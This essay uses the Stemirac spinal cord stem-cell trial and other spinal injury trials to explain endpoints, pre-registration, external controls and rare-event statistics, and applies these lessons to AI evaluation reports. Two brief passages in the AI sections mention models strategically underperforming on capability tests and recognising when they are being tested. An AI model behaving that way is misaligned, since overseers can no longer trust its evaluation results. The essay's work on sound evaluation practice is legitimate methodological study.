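# Changed endpoints and small samples: what a spinal cord stem-cell trial can teach AI evaluation reports

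## Endpoints, pre-registration and AI evaluation reports

A clinical trial is a planned test of a medical treatment on people, and an AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The developer or an outside tester publishes the results of an AI evaluation in an evaluation report. Both kinds of test are vulnerable to bias because whoever runs them usually hopes for a particular result and has many small decisions to make about what to measure, when to stop and which numbers to put first. Medical researchers have seen such decisions make weak treatments look successful, and over several decades they have developed rules to guard against this. AI testing is younger, and its rules are mostly still proposals.

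Do the practices that exaggerate a treatment's benefits in clinical trials also predict how AI developers overstate the safety or capability of their models? And which trial safeguards would still work for testing a model? The medical case is the 13-patient trial behind Stemirac, a Japanese stem-cell treatment for spinal cord injury, so the discussion covers some neurology as well as trial design.

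### An invented trial

Suppose a company has a new tablet for knee pain. It recruits 200 patients, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to the tablet and 100 to an identical dummy pill. Those on the dummy pill are the control group, and their results show roughly how everyone would have fared without the drug. Random assignment tends to even out the differences between the groups, including differences nobody thought to record. Neither the patients nor the staff who score them know who takes which pill. This is called blinding, and it keeps their hopes for the drug from influencing the scores.

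An endpoint is a measurement that researchers use to judge a study's result. The company's primary endpoint, the one that decides success, is the change in each patient's pain score between the first day and week 12, on a scale from 0 to 100. Walking speed and sleep are secondary endpoints, which add detail, but the trial still fails if pain does not improve. The success criterion is the endpoint together with the threshold and analysis that define success. In this trial, pain must fall by at least 10 points more on the tablet than on the dummy, and the difference must pass a statistical test that the company has named.

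A loosely worded endpoint can be defined in several ways, and the result may depend on which definition is used. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed a completed trial of two blood-transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Its main clinical outcome was "further bleeding". They tested eight definitions, which differed in what counted as a further bleed, how doctors established it and the time window. The odds ratio between the policies (1 means no difference) ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and five of the eight results were statistically significant. All eight could have been reported as "further bleeding". A complete endpoint therefore specifies the criteria, the method of assessment, the assessor and the time point.

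Pre-registration is a public or sealed, time-stamped record of the success criteria and analysis plan, made before anyone sees the results. The company can still amend the plan if it dates the change, declares it and gives the reason. For example, if a strike closes the clinics in week 12, it may move the final measurement to week 14. An amendment does little harm while the results are still hidden, but one made after a look at the data deserves suspicion even though the company declared it.

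Suppose the pain scores are flat but walking speed improves, and the company publishes walking speed as its primary endpoint without disclosing the change. This is outcome switching, which means reporting a different primary endpoint from the planned one without saying so. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) use the term more widely in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, for almost any mismatch between the planned and published outcomes. They caution that a mismatch does not establish bias by itself. The judgement also depends on when and why the mismatch arose, whether the researchers disclosed it and how it relates to the results.

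The walking-speed finding may still be real, but it is exploratory, meaning that it came from a search for a result. A team that checks enough measurements will usually find one that changed by chance. To confirm the finding, the company would have to run a new trial with new patients and name walking speed as the primary endpoint in advance. Clinical trials usually move from exploration to confirmation in phases. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a few people, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test that benefit in large randomised groups. Phase 4 studies follow patients once the treatment is on sale.

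Small early trials often have no control group of their own. Researchers may then use an external control, a comparison group taken from other records and not randomised within the study. For the knee tablet, these might be patients from a hospital's ten-year-old files. Any other change since then would look like an effect of the tablet.

### The AIS grades and recovery without treatment

A common endpoint in spinal cord injury trials is a change of grade on the American Spinal Injury Association Impairment Scale (AIS). An examiner tests light touch, pinprick and the strength of key muscles, then assigns a grade from A to E. The last column below gives the share of patients who later move up at least one grade, as reported in *Mechanisms of Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury AIS Grade Conversion* (Stokum, Serra and colleagues, 2025).

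| AIS grade | What the examination finds | Later improve by a grade or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | No sensation or movement in the lowest segments of the cord, which serve the area around the anus (a "complete" injury) | about 25–30% |
| B | Sensation, but no movement, below the injury and in those lowest segments | about 65–75% |
| C | Some movement below the injury, but fewer than half of the key muscles there can work against gravity | about 65–75% |
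| D | At least half of those muscles can work against gravity | about 10% |
| E | A normal examination in someone who had deficits before | – |

"Spontaneous" recovery means recovery with standard care alone, which already includes surgery to relieve pressure on the cord and support of the blood pressure. It happens because some nerve cells and fibres survive the injury but stop working, and later start again. Little of it is regrowth, since the central nervous system mostly cannot regenerate, as Stokum and colleagues point out. An early examination cannot distinguish tissue that has stopped working from dead tissue, so a patient with a grade A injury on the first day may have a partly intact cord.

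Most of this recovery happens early. *A data-driven approach to define the stages and patterns of neurological recovery* (Lauth, Torres-Espin and colleagues, 2026) modelled the course of 4,407 patients in a European registry. It found little change in the first two weeks, a steep rise until about week 10, slower and uneven gains after that, and a plateau from seven or eight months. Two decades earlier, an international panel had reached much the same view in *Guidelines for the conduct of clinical trials for spinal cord injury* (Fawcett, Curt and colleagues), which put the vast majority of recovery in the first three months, with small gains up to 18 months or longer. The panel also calculated that a trial needs more patients the sooner after injury it begins, because a treatment effect is harder to detect while everyone's scores are changing. Patients given a therapy in the first weeks are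 entering the period of fastest recovery, so a doctor who compares them only with their own earlier scores will credit the therapy with gains they would have made anyway.

An external control helps only if its patients would have recovered at the same rate as the treated patients without the treatment, and that rate varies. Across three registries, *Natural history of neurological improvement* found that 36 of 170 patients with complete injuries at chest level (21.1%) improved by at least one grade, but the rate was 29.3% for injuries in the lowest part of that region. Rates may also change over time. According to *Trends in Rates of ASIA Impairment Scale Conversion*, early studies found that about 85% of grade A patients stayed at grade A, while a later European study of patients enrolled between 2003 and 2007 found that 30% improved. The studies enrolled different kinds of patients, so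 time explains only part of the difference. Even so, if the later patients had been given an ineffective treatment and compared with the earlier ones, the treatment would seem to have doubled the rate of improvement, from about 15% to 30%.

The grade is also a rather imprecise measure of what patients care about. The step from A to B can depend on a little sensation around the anus. According to Stokum and colleagues, 14% of patients who move up from A regain functional walking. *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury* explains that a patient with grade E can still have spasticity, as well as weakness in muscles that the examination does not cover. Lauth and colleagues decided against grade change as their primary endpoint for reasons like these.

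### What an evaluation report contains

AI developers publish evaluation reports when they release a model, usually under the name "model card" or "system card". Many of the tests in them concern danger, for example whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests with 28 criteria. The main parts of a report, with their nearest counterparts in a trial, are these:

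| Part of the report | What it covers | Trial counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | The questions or jobs, and how many | The enrolled patients | Testers write the tasks themselves, and a model may have met them in training |
| Model version | The exact model, and which safeguards were on | The exact drug formulation | The version on sale may differ from the one under test |
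| Elicitation | The prompting, tools and effort used to bring out what the model can do | Dose and method of delivery | Nobody knows the best "dose", and users keep finding better ones |
| Scoring | The answer key and the graders | Assessment of the endpoint | The grader may be another AI model |
| Threshold | The score that counts for or against a capability | Success criterion | The welcome result is often a low score |
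| Claim | What the developer concludes | The trial's conclusion | One claim may rest on many tests of unequal weight |

A human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same tasks, serves some of the purposes of a control group. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without an AI model, is the closest equivalent to the knee trial because its subjects are people and the researcher can randomise them.

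McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the threshold with an invented laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer in their example registers in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence for it, and a reason to test further. The criterion is deliberately asymmetric because a multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work.

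Elicitation has the weakest counterpart in medicine, and it probably matters most. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single improvement in tools or prompting raised a model's scores enough to rival those of a much larger model. A drug company that gives too low a dose spoils its own trial, whereas a developer that puts too little effort into testing for a dangerous capability gets a reassuringly low score. Readers can judge that effort only if the report describes it, and published results often lack even basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct model-and-benchmark entries lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

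The other large difference is that a trial treats each patient once, at great expense, while a tester can run a model thousands of times. Repetition shrinks random error and lets outsiders check the work, but it also makes searching for a flattering result cheap. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that one more configuration takes "seconds and pennies", whereas the cost of recruiting people naturally limits such searches in human experiments. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Some versions showed a strong human-like bias in the models, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Her registration template therefore requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried.

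A thousand model runs are not equivalent to a thousand patients. Repeated runs on a single task provide little information about other tasks, and developers count results in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a Gemini report that counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge. Such counts cannot go directly into formulas that assume independent trials.

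Unlike trialists, AI researchers can register a plan before the subject of the test exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explored 14 existing models, registered its protocol, and ran its confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. It labelled its results on five later models exploratory.

### Can, cannot and rarely

Evaluation reports make three kinds of claim about a model, and the evidence that settles one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

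The claim that a model can do something needs only one sound demonstration. If a model completes a difficult intrusion into a test network once, without having seen the solution and without a flaw in the scoring, then it can do it, even if it fails a hundred other attempts. For dangerous abilities, readers may learn more from the best run than from the average, and McCaslin and colleagues expect both numbers to be informative in most reports. People usually overstate this kind of claim by treating one success in thirty as dependable skill. To judge how dependable the model is, readers need its success rate, which requires knowing the number of attempts.

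"The model cannot do X" is much harder to support, because it covers every prompt and tool that anyone might try, including ones not yet invented. A model may fail a test because the tester didn't find the right way to elicit the ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and adds that models can strategically underperform on capability tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also favours lower bounds, with an added safety margin, and recommends that developers also test the model without its safeguards. The best support for "cannot" is failure on an easy version of the task after a serious, documented effort at elicitation, though this supports the claim only for the methods available at the time.

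"The model rarely does X" is a claim about a rate, typically based on observing no cases of X, a situation medicine has long dealt with. If the true rate of some harmful behaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none of it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate compatible with zero events at 95% confidence. Doctors call this the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites its use in emergency medicine. Thirty runs without the behaviour are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and three hundred with a rate of about 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of trained control systems, uses the looser standard of 90% confidence and gives about 45 runs without a failure as the number needed to show a failure rate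 under 5%.

A report that gives "0%" with no denominator doesn't support any particular bound on the event rate, and because of rounding, it may not even mean there were zero events, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* observes. The test runs must also resemble the use that the claim is about. Testing a model with ordinary questions reveals little about how it responds to people trying to misuse it.

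To support a claim that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 independent runs with no harmful result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) turns this into a theorem: for any fixed scoring rule and test budget, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Adding other kinds of test may not help much if the model can tell that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for all of them, because every result then reflects that strategy. The theorem is conditional, and nobody has shown which harms are that rare. For a harm that is, the paper recommends basing the safety claim on another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

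## The thirteen-patient Stemirac trial in Japan

Stemirac consists of mesenchymal stem cells from the patient's own bone marrow. A doctor draws the marrow from the hip, technicians multiply the cells, and the patient receives them through a drip about seven weeks after the injury. The developers believe that some of these cells gather at the injury, where they reduce inflammation, release substances that protect nerves, and in some cases turn into nerve cells. In rats, about 5.5% of the infused cells reached the injury.

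Researchers at Sapporo Medical University developed the treatment and tested it in a phase 2 trial called STR01-03. Nipro, a Japanese medical products company, took over the technology and applied for approval in June 2018 based on that trial alone. The most detailed public account of the trial is the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2018) from the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews medical products for Japan's health ministry. PMDA's reviewers found most of the trial's weaknesses themselves but still recommended approval.

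### The plan

The trial took place at a single site. Patients had to be 20 to 70 years old, with a neck injury no more than 14 days old and an AIS grade of A, B or C. The team aimed for ten patients in each grade, with a minimum of five and a maximum of 20. The trial had no control group, so every patient would receive the cells, and both patients and examiners would know it.

The team enrolled 17 people and treated 13. Two left before the marrow collection, one with a suspected blood disease and the other with a high level of hepatitis B antibodies. Two more left before the infusion, one because of a chromosomal abnormality and the other because a fever prevented treatment by the day-54 deadline. These losses seem harmless because they came before treatment and so cannot reflect a bad response to it.

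The primary efficacy endpoint was the share of patients who improved by at least one AIS grade between the week before the infusion and day 220 after the injury. The secondary endpoints included improvements of two or more grades, detailed scores for strength and sensation, and a measure of independence in daily life. According to PMDA, the team set no efficacy hypothesis in advance.

STR01-03 therefore had an endpoint but no success criterion. The Sapporo team set no target for the rate of improvement, so no rate could have counted as failure. This is common in early exploratory work, and PMDA accepted the endpoint and its timing for an "exploratory evaluation". The problem is that data from the same 13 patients then became the main evidence for selling the product.

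The team sensibly graded patients again just before the infusion, which avoided crediting the cells with recovery from the first month. All 13 patients still had the grade they had received at enrolment, but this is only weak evidence that they were not improving quickly, because each grade covers a wide range. A patient with grade C can gain a good deal of strength and still be at C until half of the key muscles can work against gravity. The infusions also took place between days 43 and 54, when patients under ordinary care are usually still recovering quickly.

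### Results by grade

Twelve of the 13 patients gained at least one grade. The 95% interval in the table is the range of true improvement rates that fit each result reasonably well.

| AIS grade before treatment | Patients | Gained one grade or more (95% interval) | Gained two grades or more | Average gain in daily independence (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5, or 83% (44–97%) | 2 | 3.3 |
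| B | 2 | 2, or 100% (34–100%) | 1 | 9.5 |
| C | 5 | 5, or 100% (57–100%) | 0 | 62.8 |
| All | 13 | 12, or 92% (67–99%) | 3 | 27.2 |

For grade B, the interval runs from about a third of patients to all of them, so the result carries almost no information. For grade C, it includes the 65–75% that Stokum and colleagues give for patients on standard care alone. Only the grade A interval is entirely above the usual figure of about 25–30%.

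The grade A result looks less impressive in the last column, which comes from the Spinal Cord Independence Measure, a score for self-care, breathing, bladder and bowel control, and mobility. The six grade A patients, whose improvement is harder to explain by natural recovery, gained only 3.3 points on average and finished with scores between 0 and 14 out of 100. Three of the five counted as improved had moved only from A to B. The grade C patients gained about 63 points, a very large change in a person's life, but patients like them often recover without any cells.

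Some of the changes were also puzzlingly fast. *Intravenous infusion of auto serum-expanded autologous mesenchymal stem cells* (Honmou et al., 2021), the trial team's own paper, reported that all five grade C patients had reached grade D one day after the infusion. Nerve fibres do not regrow in a day, so an effect this fast would need another mechanism, perhaps the substances that the cells release. The change might also come from the examination itself, since a strength test depends on the patient's effort and the examiner's judgement of it, and both knew that the treatment had just been given. The team acknowledged in the paper that its study could not exclude placebo effects, natural recovery or observer bias.

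### The early stop

The trial ended with two grade B patients, although the plan required at least five. Nipro explained the shortfall to PMDA by saying that patients with grade B injuries are scarce and that the results in grades A and C had led it to expect the treatment to work in grade B as well.

PMDA agreed that recruitment would have been difficult but still called the early termination "rather inappropriate". A shortage of patients is an ordinary reason to stop short of a recruitment target, and it is unrelated to how the treated patients are doing. The second reason is more troubling. Because the trial was open, the team could see each result as it came in, and Nipro then cited the good results as a reason to stop. It could not have made that argument if the first grade A and C patients had failed to improve. A stopping rule written in advance removes this discretion, but PMDA mentions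 no such rule.

The total would have been favourable even without the stop. If the team had treated three more grade B patients and none had improved, the result would have been 12 of 16, or 75%. But because of the stop, the claim about grade B rests on two people. Stemirac's approval nevertheless covers that grade.

The approval also covers children and people with injuries below the neck, though the trial included neither. PMDA reasoned that the cells should act the same way wherever the cord is damaged, and asked Nipro to collect the missing data after launch. But it refused to extend the approval to grade D injuries, which Nipro had also argued for, or to injuries without a traumatic cause.

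### A borrowed comparison group

For its external control, Nipro searched the medical literature for studies that had graded patients 30 days after injury and again at one year, and found only the reports of Scivoletto and colleagues relevant. In those reports, 4.8% of grade A patients improved by at least one grade, as did about 47% of grade B patients and 55% of grade C patients. Compared with those figures, the trial's 83%, 100% and 100% look like a dramatic effect.

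PMDA objected that the two groups of patients were too different. All 13 Stemirac patients had neck injuries from accidents. More than half of Scivoletto's patients had injuries with no traumatic cause, and only 81 had neck injuries, while 147 had injuries at chest level and 54 lower down. Recovery rates vary with the level of the injury, so the difference in level alone could distort the comparison.

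The timing also differed, in a way that should have favored the untreated patients. Their follow-up began at day 30 and lasted most of a year, while the Stemirac patients' follow-up ran from around week seven to day 220. If the groups had been otherwise alike, matching the timing would probably have widened the gap between them. Nobody can say whether the differences in cause and level of injury widened or narrowed that gap.

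The apparent size of the effect in grade A patients depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. An improvement rate of 83% is about 17 times Scivoletto's 4.8%, but only about three times the 25–30% in Stokum and colleagues' review. The higher figure generally includes recovery during the first weeks after injury, so it is too high a benchmark for patients whose treatment began in week seven. But the 4.8% comes from only 84 grade A patients with a mixture of causes and injury levels, which is weak evidence for such a low rate.

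### Did the primary endpoint change?

Two accounts of the trial differ on its primary endpoint. If the endpoint changed mid-study, that would be more serious than anything described so far. In PMDA's review, the primary efficacy endpoint is a gain of at least one AIS grade. *Scientists repair spinal cord injuries using patients’ stem cells*, a European Pharmaceutical Review news article about the 2021 paper, lists feasibility and safety as the primary endpoints and neurological improvement as a secondary one. In their abstract, Honmou and colleagues say that the study's aim was to assess safety and feasibility and that they also assessed function, but they do not call any endpoint primary.

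By August 2018, at least two years had passed since the most recent patient's injury, so the last day-220 examination took place in early 2017 at the latest. The paper appeared in February 2021. Its wording therefore cannot itself be a mid-trial change, though it may be a new description of the finished trial.

The two accounts may not conflict, because a trial can have one primary endpoint for safety and another for efficacy. PMDA used the phrase "primary efficacy endpoint" and also listed safety among the main endpoints. Outcome switching usually makes the flattering result more prominent, but the later account moves that result, 12 of 13, down to second place.

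No mid-study endpoint change is documented. PMDA inspected the trial's documents and site and reported no obstacle to relying on them. Honmou and colleagues mention no change in their abstract. Nipro's *STEMIRAC® Inj* (2026), the official product label, describes the same AIS measure as the 2018 review. Anyone who alleges a change would have to show it in dated versions of the protocol or registry entry (JMA-IIA00154, now jRCT2091220154). Without that evidence, the change is a suspicion and does not belong with the early stop, the missing efficacy hypothesis and the poor external control, all of which PMDA documented.

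Two accounts of the results contain small exaggerations that favour the treatment. Honmou and colleagues wrote that both functional measures improved in all patients, but PMDA's table shows that one patient gained nothing in daily independence. European Pharmaceutical Review opened its article by saying that all 13 patients improved neurologically, though it gave the correct figure, 12, further down.

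### Conditional approval and its critics

Japan approved Stemirac on 28 December 2018 under a route only for regenerative products. The health ministry may approve such a product once its efficacy can be "presumed", according to the Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承* (春夏冬, 2026). The approval lasts at most seven years, during which the company sells the product, collects data on the patients who receive it, and applies again. Stemirac got the full seven years, and the national insurance system set a price of about 15 million yen per treatment.

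In January 2019, *Nature* published the views of ten specialists in stem cells or spinal cord injury who were not involved in the work. They thought the evidence was insufficient and the approval premature. They mainly objected that such a small trial, without blinding or controls, could not separate an effect of the cells from natural recovery. They also worried about safety because infused cells can cause clots in the lungs.

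PMDA had already conceded most of this. Its reviewers had written that the trial should have had control data and that spontaneous recovery or rehabilitation might explain the results. But they argued that the legal test was different: whether the treatment was likely enough to work that patients with few other options should have access while the company gathered better evidence. They thought the treatment met that test, citing the 12 improvements, the rise in functional scores and, in particular, two grade A patients who had gained two grades, which they considered unlikely to happen spontaneously. PMDA's outside advisers supported the conclusion.

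The critics were right about the trial's weaknesses, and PMDA did not really dispute them. The two sides disagreed about how much evidence should be required before the treatment was sold. By PMDA's account, the evidence hardest to explain by natural recovery came from two patients, who finished with independence scores of 14 and 11 out of 100.

Conditional approval also made the best kind of evidence harder to get, although it was granted on the promise of better evidence later. PMDA's reviewers wrote that the ideal next study would be randomised and double-blind, but that it would be difficult to carry out once patients could obtain the product. Few people with a fresh spinal cord injury would accept an even chance of a placebo infusion when the hospital can order the real one.

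### A stricter endpoint for the follow-up

Nipro proposed to compare patients who received Stemirac with eligible patients who did not. For grade A patients, its draft kept the trial's endpoint, a gain of at least one grade. PMDA rejected this because a move from A to B reflects a partial return of sensation, and the reviewers wanted a more objective endpoint for a study without blinding. They asked for a gain of at least two grades, which takes a grade A patient to at least C and means some movement has returned. For grades B and C, they accepted a gain of one grade because it reflects better movement in those patients. Examiners would film the assessments, and a central committee would check the grades against the video.

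This is the only documented change of a primary endpoint in the Stemirac record, and it is nearly the opposite of outcome switching. The regulator asked for the change before follow-up began and gave its reason in writing, and the new endpoint made success harder to achieve. The planned sample sizes changed with the endpoint. The first draft had called for 17 grade A patients in each group and 32 with grade B or C. The new plan called for 27 treated patients and 54 controls in grade A, and 63 treated patients and 125 controls in grades B and C combined.

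Nipro kept to these endpoints. They appear in the regulator's 2018 review, in the study's entry in the Japan Registry of Clinical Trials (jRCT), *Evaluation of efficacy and safety of autologous bone marrow mesenchymal stem cells* (2021), and in the 2026 label. The registry entry is dated 10 December 2021, about two and a half years after sales began in May 2019, so on its own it is weak evidence that the endpoints were set in advance. The regulator's review provides earlier evidence, since it dates from November 2018. But it is an imperfect substitute for pre-registration, because the public version blacks out the significance level, the name of the statistical test and the improvement rates that the company assumed. Outsiders would want to check these parts of the success criterion.

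### The post-marketing results

Nipro applied for full approval on 14 November 2025, about six weeks before the conditional one would have expired, and announced it three days later, as Pharma Japan's *Nipro Files for Full Approval of Stemirac Cell Therapy* (2025) reported. A health ministry panel endorsed the application on 15 October 2026, in a closed session. The next day the health minister called it the first product to progress from conditional to full approval. Two earlier ones, HeartSheet and Collategene, had fallen short. At that point no efficacy figures were public. Full approval followed on 16 November 2026, and the revised label contains the results:

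| | Grade A | Grades B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint, from weeks 6–8 to month 6 | Gain of two grades or more | Gain of one grade or more |
| Planned for analysis (treated / controls) | 27 / 54 | 63 / 125 |
| Analysed (treated / controls) | 19 / 26 | 54 / 40 |
| Treated patients who improved | 8 (42.1%) | 32 (59.3%) |
| Controls who improved | 1 (3.8%) | 10 (25.0%) |
| p-value | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
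| Average rehabilitation (treated / controls) | 993 / 481 units | 1,044 / 579 units |

This is much better evidence than the trial. The controls were Japanese patients of the same period, the endpoints were on record years earlier, and both groups started from a grade assigned at the same stage after injury. The differences are large. Nipro did not adjust for testing two groups of patients, which makes a chance success more likely, but both results would easily remain significant after the usual correction. The safety record is also reassuring. Among 198 patients, Nipro found 35 adverse events possibly linked to the treatment. None was serious, and 32 were anaemia from the blood collection.

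The main difficulty in comparing the groups is that the treated patients had much more rehabilitation. In Japan a unit is 20 minutes of therapy, so the treated grade A patients had about 330 hours and their controls about 160. In grades B and C the figures were roughly 350 and 190 hours. The extra therapy may have caused some of the improvement. The improvement may also have led to more therapy, if patients who regain movement can do more and their doctors prescribe it. Patients were also not randomly assigned to receive Stemirac. They had to be fit enough to give about a litre of blood over several weeks and be in the care of a hospital equipped to offer the treatment. PMDA had warned of this kind of selection bias in 2018.

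The old external control, which Nipro itself chose in 2018, gives another reason for caution. Among Scivoletto's grade B and C patients combined, about 54% improved by at least one grade without Stemirac, compared with 59% of Nipro's treated patients and 25% of its controls. The comparison is unfair to Stemirac, because Scivoletto's patients started earlier and had longer to recover. But it raises the possibility that part of the gap between Nipro's treated patients and controls in grades B and C arose because the controls did unusually badly.

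The follow-up also shows how far the 13-patient trial could mislead. All seven patients in grades B and C improved in the trial, but in wider use the rate fell to 59%. The rate of two-grade gains in grade A, the result PMDA had relied on most, did not fall. It was two of six in the trial and eight of 19 afterwards.

All four groups ended smaller than planned. Nipro registered 206 treated patients, slightly more than the 198 it had expected to need, but only 263 controls instead of 414. Many treated patients and controls were left out of the analysis because of their age, injury level or grade. The plan was to run the final analysis once the target numbers were reached. The most likely reason for going ahead without them is the seven-year limit. If so, the shortfall is less suspicious than the early stop in STR01-03, because the ministry set that deadline in 2018, before anyone could know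 the results.

When announcing the panel's decision, the minister described patients who had become able to walk after receiving Stemirac and rehabilitation. The label contains no figures on walking and does not separate the effect of the cells from that of rehabilitation. The ministry has left that question partly open. As a condition of full approval, Nipro must keep surveying every patient, including their rehabilitation, until it has data on a set number of cases.

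## What happened across other trials: repeat tests and audits of switched outcomes

Stemirac's early results shrank in wider use but did not disappear. Three other treatments for spinal cord injury, the cell therapies ProCord and HuCNS-SC and the drug VX-210, did worse. Each seemed to help a small number of patients when tested without a control group, but then had disappointing results in a randomised comparison.

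Individual histories like these show how a misleading result can arise, but not how often, because a treatment that fails after a promising start attracts more attention than one that never looked promising. Audits are more useful for judging frequency because they cover large batches of trials, comparing the endpoints each team planned with the ones it published.

### Three early successes that did not last

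| Treatment | Early result, no control group | Later randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ProCord | 3 of 8 patients improved from grade A to C | 2 of 26 treated patients did so, and 2 of 17 controls |
| VX-210 | Average gains of 21.3 and 27.3 points (out of 100) in the two best dose groups | Gains in arm strength (out of 50) of 10.1 points with the drug and 10.8 with placebo |
| HuCNS-SC | 4 of 6 patients improved in strength and dexterity | Treated patients gained slightly more strength, but too little to continue |

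ProCord consisted of the patient's own macrophages, immune cells that clear away damaged tissue. Technicians activated the cells by keeping them with a piece of the patient's skin for 37 hours, and a surgeon injected them into the spinal cord about two weeks after the injury. Three of the first eight patients reached grade C, but none of the next six did. The success rate had fallen from 38% to 23% (three of 13, excluding one patient with a severed cord) by the time the developer calculated how many patients a controlled trial would need.

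For that calculation it consulted American and Israeli databases, which suggested that only 3% of untreated patients would move from grade A to grade C. Its advisers still wanted an untreated group within the trial, because no database matched the entry criteria. According to *Autologous incubated macrophage therapy in acute, complete spinal cord injury* (2012), 8% of the treated patients and 12% of the controls reached grade C. Without the control group, the treated patients would have been compared with the databases' 3%, and the treatment would have appeared to more than double the chance of recovery.

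The primary endpoint was any improvement from grade A. Ten of 17 controls (59%) improved, compared with seven of 26 treated patients (27%), a difference with a p-value of 0.053. Because the trial was exploratory, the developer had planned to accept a p-value below 0.20 as evidence of benefit. A difference this large in favor of treatment would therefore have counted as a success.

The controls' 59% is about twice the usual rate for grade A. Chance may explain some of that in a group of 17, and the entry criteria may explain more. The trial excluded anyone whose scan showed a severed cord or more than 3 cm of bleeding in it. Its call centre considered 1,816 people, and only 50 entered the trial. People selected this way probably have better prospects than the average patient in a database, whatever treatment they get.

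VX-210 blocks Rho, an enzyme that helps stop damaged nerve fibres from regrowing. Everyone in the first trial received the drug, at one of several doses. The gains of 21.3 and 27.3 points are the 12-month results for patients with neck injuries in the two dose groups that improved most. Patients with chest-level injuries showed little effect.

Fehlings, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported a much stricter test in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Local Delivery of a Rho Inhibitor (VX-210)*. In this double-blind trial, surgeons at sites in the United States and Canada applied either the drug or a placebo to the membrane around the cord during an operation that began within 72 hours of the injury. The primary endpoint was the gain in arm strength after six months, and the team calculated the sample size assuming the drug would add 4 points.

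The team also wrote a stopping rule in advance. Once about a third of the patients had reached six months, the team would end the trial if the drug's lead was under 1.19 points, or if the chance of eventual success, given the data so far, was under 10.6%. The chance of success was below that limit, so the team stopped the trial. In the final analysis, the placebo group had gained 0.7 points more than the drug group. The 95% interval runs from 5.1 points in favour of the placebo to 3.7 points in favour of the drug, so even the end most favourable to the drug is below the assumed 4 points.

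The placebo patients provide information that the first trial lacked. They gained almost 11 points in the arms alone. Of the 20 with a recorded grade at six months, six had improved by at least two grades, as had four of 15 patients on the drug. PMDA considered gains of that size unlikely to be spontaneous when it reviewed Stemirac, but those patients began treatment in week seven, when they had less natural recovery ahead of them.

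The controlled trial, however, tested a 9 mg dose, while the largest early gain had come at 3 mg. The original plan included a 3 mg group, but the team removed it in a protocol amendment in April 2017. Fehlings and colleagues explain that the team wanted to finish sooner and get more of the drug to its target, and that it thought the first trial was too small to show which dose worked best. Readers who disagree with the decision can still see when and why the team made it.

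Surgeons injected HuCNS-SC, which consisted of human neural stem cells, into the spinal cord. StemCells, Inc. (2015) announced six-month results for its first six patients that November. The researcher who had led the company's previous study called them the first clinical evidence that a cell transplant improves strength and function after spinal cord injury. The patients were 10 to 23 months past their injuries, so natural recovery is a weaker explanation than it was for ProCord or VX-210. But there was no control group, and the company counted four patients as improved based on an "overall pattern" across two sets of tests, which left room for judgement. The full trial had a narrower primary endpoint, the change in arm strength.

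Six months later the company ended the trial. StemCells, Inc.'s *Company to Commence Orderly Wind Down of Operations* (2016) explains that the gains in the first six patients had declined by month 12, so the company looked at the second group's results earlier than planned. That group was randomised, with six patients treated and four untreated. The treated patients had gained more arm strength, but the difference was so small that a monitoring committee of three clinicians thought the trial unlikely to succeed and recommended stopping it. Ten patients are too few to show that the cells had no effect.

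Two research groups at the University of California, Irvine, later offered a possible explanation for the failure. In their mouse experiments, described in Alzforum's *Clinical-Grade Stem Cells Fail to Replicate Benefit of Research Lines*, the company's research-grade cells helped but its clinical-grade cells did not. This makes the early results harder to explain, because if the cells that surgeons gave the first six patients were inactive, the patients' improvement at six months came from something else.

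Papers can also keep citing early successes after a better trial has contradicted them. *Biomaterial and Therapeutic Approaches for the Manipulation of Macrophage Phenotype*, a review that cites work from 2013, gives ProCord's three recoveries out of eight and describes the trial as suspended since 2009, without any updates, although the phase 2 results had appeared in 2012. Platt, David and Fessler (2020), in *Stem Cell Clinical Trials in Spinal Cord Injury*, attributed the end of the HuCNS-SC trial to "financial considerations". Money did play a part, since the company had only about $5.5 million left. Platt and co-authors also reported that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But they left out the failed futility analysis and cited the trial as an example of their claim that most American trials had shown promising results.

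### Japan's other conditional approvals

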